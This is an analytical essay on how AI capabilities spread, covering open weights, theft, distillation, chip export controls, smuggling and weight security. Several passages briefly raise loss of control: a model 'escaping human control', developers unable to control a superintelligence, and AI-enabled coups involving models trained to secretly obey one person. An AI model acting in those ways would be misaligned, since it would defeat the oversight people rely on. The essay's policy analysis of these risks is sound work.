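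The recipient can also improve the model. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from its earlier model, K3, by adding a large amount of further reinforcement learning and changing some internal layers. K3's weights were public too, so another developer with enough chips, engineers and practice problems could have attempted the same. Weights don't include the training data, code and experience that produced them, so a recipient who wants to build the next generation from scratch still has most of the work to do.

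Theft gives a newcomer the same kind of file, possibly of a model that its owner never released. Copying 5.6 terabytes at one gigabit a second takes about 12 hours. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the file publicly online. A thief still needs chips, and engineers who can get an unfamiliar model to run, perhaps without its documentation. The stolen file also stays the same while other developers build better models, so a thief who cannot steal again or do good research will fall behind.

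Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a stronger model would cost a newcomer $40,000 at $20 per million tokens, which is twice Kimi's price. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on those answers would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than $2,000 of chip time.

These figures look very small because they assume the newcomer already has a good base model, though it can download one. The newcomer also needs continued access to the stronger model, whose owner may notice a million systematic questions and close the account. The newcomer's model also learns mainly about the topics those questions cover.

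DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it solved 47 per cent. Copying a model that had already learned to reason was cheaper and worked better than repeating the learning process, at least for a small model in a field where answers are easy to check.

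Newcomers can learn a method from a publication, but they have to supply the chips, data and engineers themselves. One widely published method is to divide a model into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 of these plus one that is always active, and uses 8 of the 256 for each token. A model built this way can have trillions of weights but need only as much computation as a much smaller one. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists more than ten techniques that DeepSeek and Moonshot have disclosed. These reports make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability, so they contribute to the algorithmic gain in the formula.

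Experienced engineers know things that publications usually omit. METR warns that records of successful experiments leave out the ideas that people tried and abandoned. An engineer who remembers those ideas can save a new employer months of repeating them, and can also recognise why a large training run is failing. A group of people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now has the best public model on several measures. But the founders also needed investors to pay for the chips, and a single recruit can do little without a team.

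### How far behind are the open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available model. It measures the lag by finding when a closed model first matched the open model's score on a common index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader on that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

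Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grew by a day each day after that because the model stayed the same, so its length depends partly on when it is measured. An average is steadier, and Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026.

In cybersecurity the gap appears wider. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at 6 to 7 months. Earlier in the year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with older closed ones and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

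These delays are far shorter than those in the cost table. A group with $10 million would wait about three years to train the $700 million model itself, but may be able to download a comparable model within months. For such a group, the cost of training hardly matters as long as a richer developer keeps publishing its weights.

The lags are also shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, as it does when it doubles every six months, and algorithms improve 2.83-fold. The leader's progress is then equivalent to an 11-fold yearly increase in compute. A rival with the same methods, the same growth and a tenth of the compute should trail by

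ln 10 / ln 11.3 = 0.95 years

or about 11 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also finds it surprising that closed models have not pulled further ahead, according to a summary in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. Distillation and published methods could explain part of the difference. So could leading companies' habit of spending much of their compute on customers and experiments instead of on one enormous model. Or the tests may flatter the open models.

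There is good evidence that some tests understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind where the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months behind where they were private. A developer can train on public questions, either deliberately or because they appear in text from the internet, and its model will then score better on them than on unfamiliar problems.

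How well Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, compares with closed models depends heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 65.7 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. But on Agent Arena, which judges models by what happens when real users give them long tasks, it came 13th overall, though first among open models. Lambert thinks closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he also writes that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

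Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ even for older models. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B just 71 days behind when it appeared in July 2024. By the tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, an open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only that month, 16 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release.

The true gap is even longer, because Raschka can date only the models that companies have released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it three months after that, they are six months behind what the company's own staff could use.

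A lag in months is also a poor guide to how dangerous the trailing model is. If progress speeds up, a three-month lag means a larger gap in ability than it used to. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist.

### Does the delay give defenders time?

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs help leading developers as well as newcomers. A given ability costs less each year, which helps newcomers and which they call the "access effect". A given budget also buys more ability each year, which they call the "performance effect". If better methods let a developer with $10 million match what $100 million bought before, a developer with $100 million can use the same methods to go further. In practice, large developers also raise their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead.

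If designing a biological weapon or escaping human control takes a very capable model, the largest developers will probably reach that level first, and others will follow. Until the others catch up, the leader can discover the danger, warn the government and help build defences. In cybersecurity, for instance, the leading model can search for holes in widely used software before weaker models can find them.

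The window is long enough only if

time to notice + time to build a defence + time to install it < lag

If the defenders' three steps take one, two and four months, they need seven months in total, so a lag of six months is too short. If the developer notices the danger and shares a warning three months before it releases the model, the defenders have nine months and can finish. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large developers to test their models thoroughly and governments to set up ways of sharing the results.

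Recent experience with hacking is discouraging. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare as the lag between frontier and open-weight models shrinks. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets their statement to mean that they no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

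Publishing a security fix can even help attackers. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before most users receive the update, so users remain exposed until it arrives, even if the developers found the flaw first. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

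Pilz and colleagues recognise that a better model may not be enough to protect people in every field. In biology, an attacker may need to design only one pathogen, while defenders have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade millions of people to take it. They want governments to look for such abilities early and be ready to restrict their spread. Their argument also assumes that more ability keeps bringing more advantage. Where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for programs that read handwritten digits, the leader stops gaining and everyone else catches up.

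The value of a delay also depends on whom it holds back. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A state competing with the United States would gain much less from last year's model than from this year's, so even a short lag hurts it. A terrorist needs only a model that can help with the attack, and a lag just postpones access to one.

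If the main danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, a lag among newcomers offers little protection, because the leader is likely to face that danger first. The lag also gives defenders no head start if the leader publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or if a thief copies them before anyone has recognised the danger.

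## Can governments raise the barriers?

A newcomer needs chips, and either a finished model or the knowledge to train one. Governments have tried to restrict all three. They have worked hardest on chips, because a chip is harder to copy than a file or an idea.

### Why so few firms make AI chips

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC prints them with machines from ASML. The most advanced machines fire a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors use this light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon. ASML took about two decades to turn this technology into a product. No other company sells such a machine, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

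A newcomer with the right machines would still have to learn to use them. If a factory leaves *D* random defects per square centimetre, the share of chips of area *A* that have none is

e^(−*DA*)

An H100 chip measures about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of the chips are flawless, but with 0.3 only 9 per cent are. Manufacturers salvage many of the others by switching off the faulty parts, so they waste less than these figures suggest. But the advantage of experience is still large, and it is self-reinforcing, because TSMC's low defect rate attracts customers whose orders pay for its next factory.

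Chinese factories have to print advanced chips with older machines, which takes more steps and causes more defects. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually because they would make so much money by doing so.

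### How the controls developed

In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a list of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. In October 2022 it began to require licences for exports to China of all chips above a certain level of performance. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. A year after the first chip rule, a second one stopped H800 sales to China. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

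American policy then loosened. The United States allowed exports of the H20 again in July 2025, but China restricted imports. Since January 2026, American officials have considered exports of the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the change could permit sales of up to a million chips.

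Chinese companies could also buy chips abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. This left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, without a licence (Quartz, 2026). A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, told exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate.

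Renting Nvidia chips was simpler still, and generally legal. A Chinese developer could use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing anything.

### The rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. They could complete a training run of nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation.

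The rule adds together data centres that operate as one, so an owner cannot evade it by dividing a site on paper. It also applies when the owner of chips exported for another purpose starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is American. The four South-East Asian countries were included because so many chips had disappeared on the way through the region.

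A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would work well for experiments and for answering users' queries, but slow connections would hamper a single large training run spread across all of them. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, which gives Chinese customers a reason to hide their identity behind shell companies.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

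Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 times the 8,000 chips that a secret project would need for a year-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate's 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One half of the estimate starts from indictments and press investigations:

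chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that reached China / share of smuggling that comes to light

The known smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total smuggled into China is 600,000. If 80 per cent is detected, the total is about 190,000, and if only 10 per cent is, it is 1.5 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows the right percentage.

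In one of the two largest cases on the list, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation has yet led to a conviction, and some of the missing chips may not be in China.

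The other half of the estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each one sells. It gives a similar answer, but it draws on earlier work by CNAS (2025), which found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese websites and warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

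### Could a chip report where it is?

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make exporters guard against the diversion of chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods, and puts the government's cost at $12 million up to 2031.

A location tracker can work by timing a chip's replies to a trusted server, say in Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is within 100*t* kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can slow a reply down, which makes the chip look further away, but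 cannot speed it up. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and keep it in Singapore, or unplug the chip, which works only if nobody investigates the missing replies.

The chip industry's trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which makes it harder to believe that the requirements are infeasible.

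The bill has weaknesses even if the technology works. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose among the methods and might settle for "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips for the day, much as someone cheating on nuclear inspections might borrow uranium. The department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. A chip that is in Malaysia, as declared, may still be used remotely by a customer in Beijing, so location checks need to be combined with the rule on remote access.

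Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other bills would also be attached. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. By 8 December the House's text of the defence bill contained all three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

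### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, adding three months to its average lag even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. Its rival Z.AI has reportedly missed a November date for its next large model, and the new rule may delay the model until 2027. Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate the damage when they talk to reporters, but they also have reason to play it down to reassure investors.

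Other evidence suggests that scarcity makes developers more efficient. DeepSeek's low-cost models are the best-known example. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. It is hard to tell how much of this efficiency the controls caused, since any developer would like to save money. Chinese developers' success is also a poor guide to how well the controls would work if officials enforced them, because the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

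Chinese chipmaking is advancing too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made a working chip. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study from December 2026, compares two American policies. Strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would be between 5 and 17, depending mainly on how fast China expanded its own production. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the ratio would be between 3 and 5 that year.

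On the assumptions that gave an 11-month lag for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, a rival with a sixth would lag by about 9 months and one with a twelfth by about 12. Strict enforcement would therefore add a little over three months, a smaller effect than the ratios suggest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is right in a disagreement that Rhodium describes. Anthropic and its allies think automated AI research may soon turn a short lead into a decisive one, and that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, expects gradual progress and argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's chip industry. Anthropic and Nvidia each stand to gain from the policy they recommend.

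### Guarding the weights and the answers

Chip controls don't stop anyone from stealing a finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It defines five levels of security, from one that would stop an amateur to one that would stop the best-equipped states trying their hardest. Nevo and colleagues judged that reaching the highest level would take years and require help from governments.

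Most of the measures are ordinary good practice, such as keeping few copies and giving few employees access to them. A more specialised one is to limit outgoing traffic, which makes a large file slow to copy. At 10 megabits a second, copying a file as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 52 days instead of 12 hours. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025. They are harder to maintain when a model serves millions of customers from many data centres, and they do not stop an employee with access to the disks.

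The US government briefly planned to control model weights directly. The AI Diffusion Rule included the first export controls on the weights of closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. These controls applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration never enforced them, and the November 2026 rule removed them.

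Distillation is harder to prevent than theft, because the developer sells the answers that a rival uses to train its model. Companies can check customers' identities, look for accounts that send systematic questions, and hide the model's detailed reasoning, because a copy learns more from it than from the final answer. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 per account on average, so many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers.

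These defences seem to have some effect. One of the people who spoke about Z.AI's late model blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that American officials think some distillation may violate intellectual property rights, but a lawsuit would do little against a company in Beijing. The defences also disadvantage honest customers, because hiding a model's reasoning prevents them from checking it. Anyone may distil an open-weight model, so American companies can protect only the part of their lead that open models have not yet matched.

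### Why nobody can take back a release

A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model within hours. Once the weights are public, every download is a complete copy that works without the developer. If 10,000 people have the file and 99.9 per cent of them delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can publish it again.

Some developers therefore release models in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse before each step. Two graduate students trained their own copy of the largest version for about $50,000 before OpenAI released it, so the staged release delayed access by months at most. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, so that they would have a few months to repair important software before similar models became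 common.

Moonshot tried a different precaution in October 2026, when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
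| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3, presumably because finding flaws is close to ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would push cyber abilities beyond what already exists. It met that aim, since DeepSeek's model was already slightly better at the test. If every developer followed the same rule, however, the most dangerous open model would always come from the least careful developer.

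Users can also train the missing skill back in. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a small model's training data. They report in *Deep Ignorance* that the model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than models with other safeguards withstood. Training a model with as many active weights as Kimi on that much text would cost a few hundred dollars in chip time. Filtering therefore mainly stops people who lack the right text or the skill to train a model on it. It may also work better for biology than for hacking, because the dangerous facts in biology are fairly specialised.

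### Restricting knowledge and people

In 1940 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor, and they kept the result secret. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that it was unsuitable, so Germany's reactor programme depended on scarce heavy water instead. Secrecy rarely works better than this, and it had failed a year earlier, when Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to withhold his work on fission and Joliot-Curie published it anyway.

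Secrecy has delayed competitors less in AI. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method. A good team can often reproduce a result once it knows the result is possible. A government that banned papers describing such methods would also keep them from researchers who look for mistakes and dangers, and in the United States it would have to overcome the constitutional protection of speech.

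Limits on people can do even more harm. In 1950 American officials suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communism and took away his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. MacroPolo estimated from a survey of authors at a leading conference in 2022 that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China. A policy that drove them out would likewise transfer more knowledge than it protected. But a few people with rare practical experience can matter a great deal, as when former ASML engineers reportedly helped to build China's prototype machine. Narrow rules for such people do less harm than broad ones based on nationality.

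### Whom are the barriers for?

People who argue about AI "non-proliferation" often have different kinds of newcomer in mind, and a control that works against one kind may be useless against another.

| Aim | What helps | What hardly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous models from terrorists | Withholding weights, filtering training data, preventing theft | Chip controls, since three servers can run a leading open model |
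| Slow a rival state | Controls on chips, chipmaking machines, remote access and distillation | Filtering, which a state can reverse |
| Keep the number of leading developers small | Licences for very large data centres and training runs, at home as well as abroad | Export controls, which do not affect domestic newcomers |

Under the threshold for remote access, a data centre can provide up to 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. That limit is sensible if the aim is to slow a state, but too high to stop a criminal group, which could do a lot with 24. Slowing a state can also help to restrict terrorists, because the best open models are Chinese and slowing their developers would delay what terrorists can download. China also worries about terrorists and hackers, and in October it proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software. Washington and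 Beijing may therefore be able to agree to keep some models away from everyone else while they continue to compete over chips.

### Would higher barriers do more harm than good?

Barriers that keep terrorists and rivals from building advanced AI also protect those already building it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because it would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. If the law allowed only three companies to build such systems, a president or a chief executive would have fewer people to win over. The companies would also have less reason to keep prices low. American companies would benefit if cheaper Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro disappeared.

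Open weights are only a partial remedy for this. A citizen who can download a model still has no data centre, and a government running a million copies has a large advantage over people running a few. The high cost of training concentrates power even without controls. Davidson and his colleagues would rather give several independent bodies access to the strongest models and have outsiders check that nobody has trained them to secretly obey one person. A licence could require both, but the government would enforce it and is one of the possible culprits.

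Restrictions also hinder science and defence. Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, and a hospital may want to run a model without sending patients' records to anyone. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations search their own software for flaws. Developers could meet some of these needs by giving vetted researchers and defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but someone has to vet them, and small or foreign organisations tend to get access last. Restrictions do the least harm when they are temporary and apply to a few abilities, such as designing pathogens.

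A more basic objection is that barriers direct effort to the wrong place. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments cannot enforce non-proliferation for long, and that relying on it is fragile because a single leak defeats it. It recommends resilience instead, which means making society harder to harm, whoever has the AI. AI Frontiers similarly recommends working through safety standards and existing regulators, such as those for medicines and aviation, and says that export controls provide only temporary help. Much of this is persuasive, because better-protected software also helps against human hackers, and firms that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

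But governments and companies would build resilience during the window, and that takes time. Vaccines, for example, have to be tested and manufactured, and better AI only partly speeds that up. Measures such as better software security and controls on DNA synthesis also offer little protection against a superintelligence that its own developer cannot control, or a state that gains a decisive advantage. Supporters of resilience mostly answer that a sudden leap to either is unlikely.
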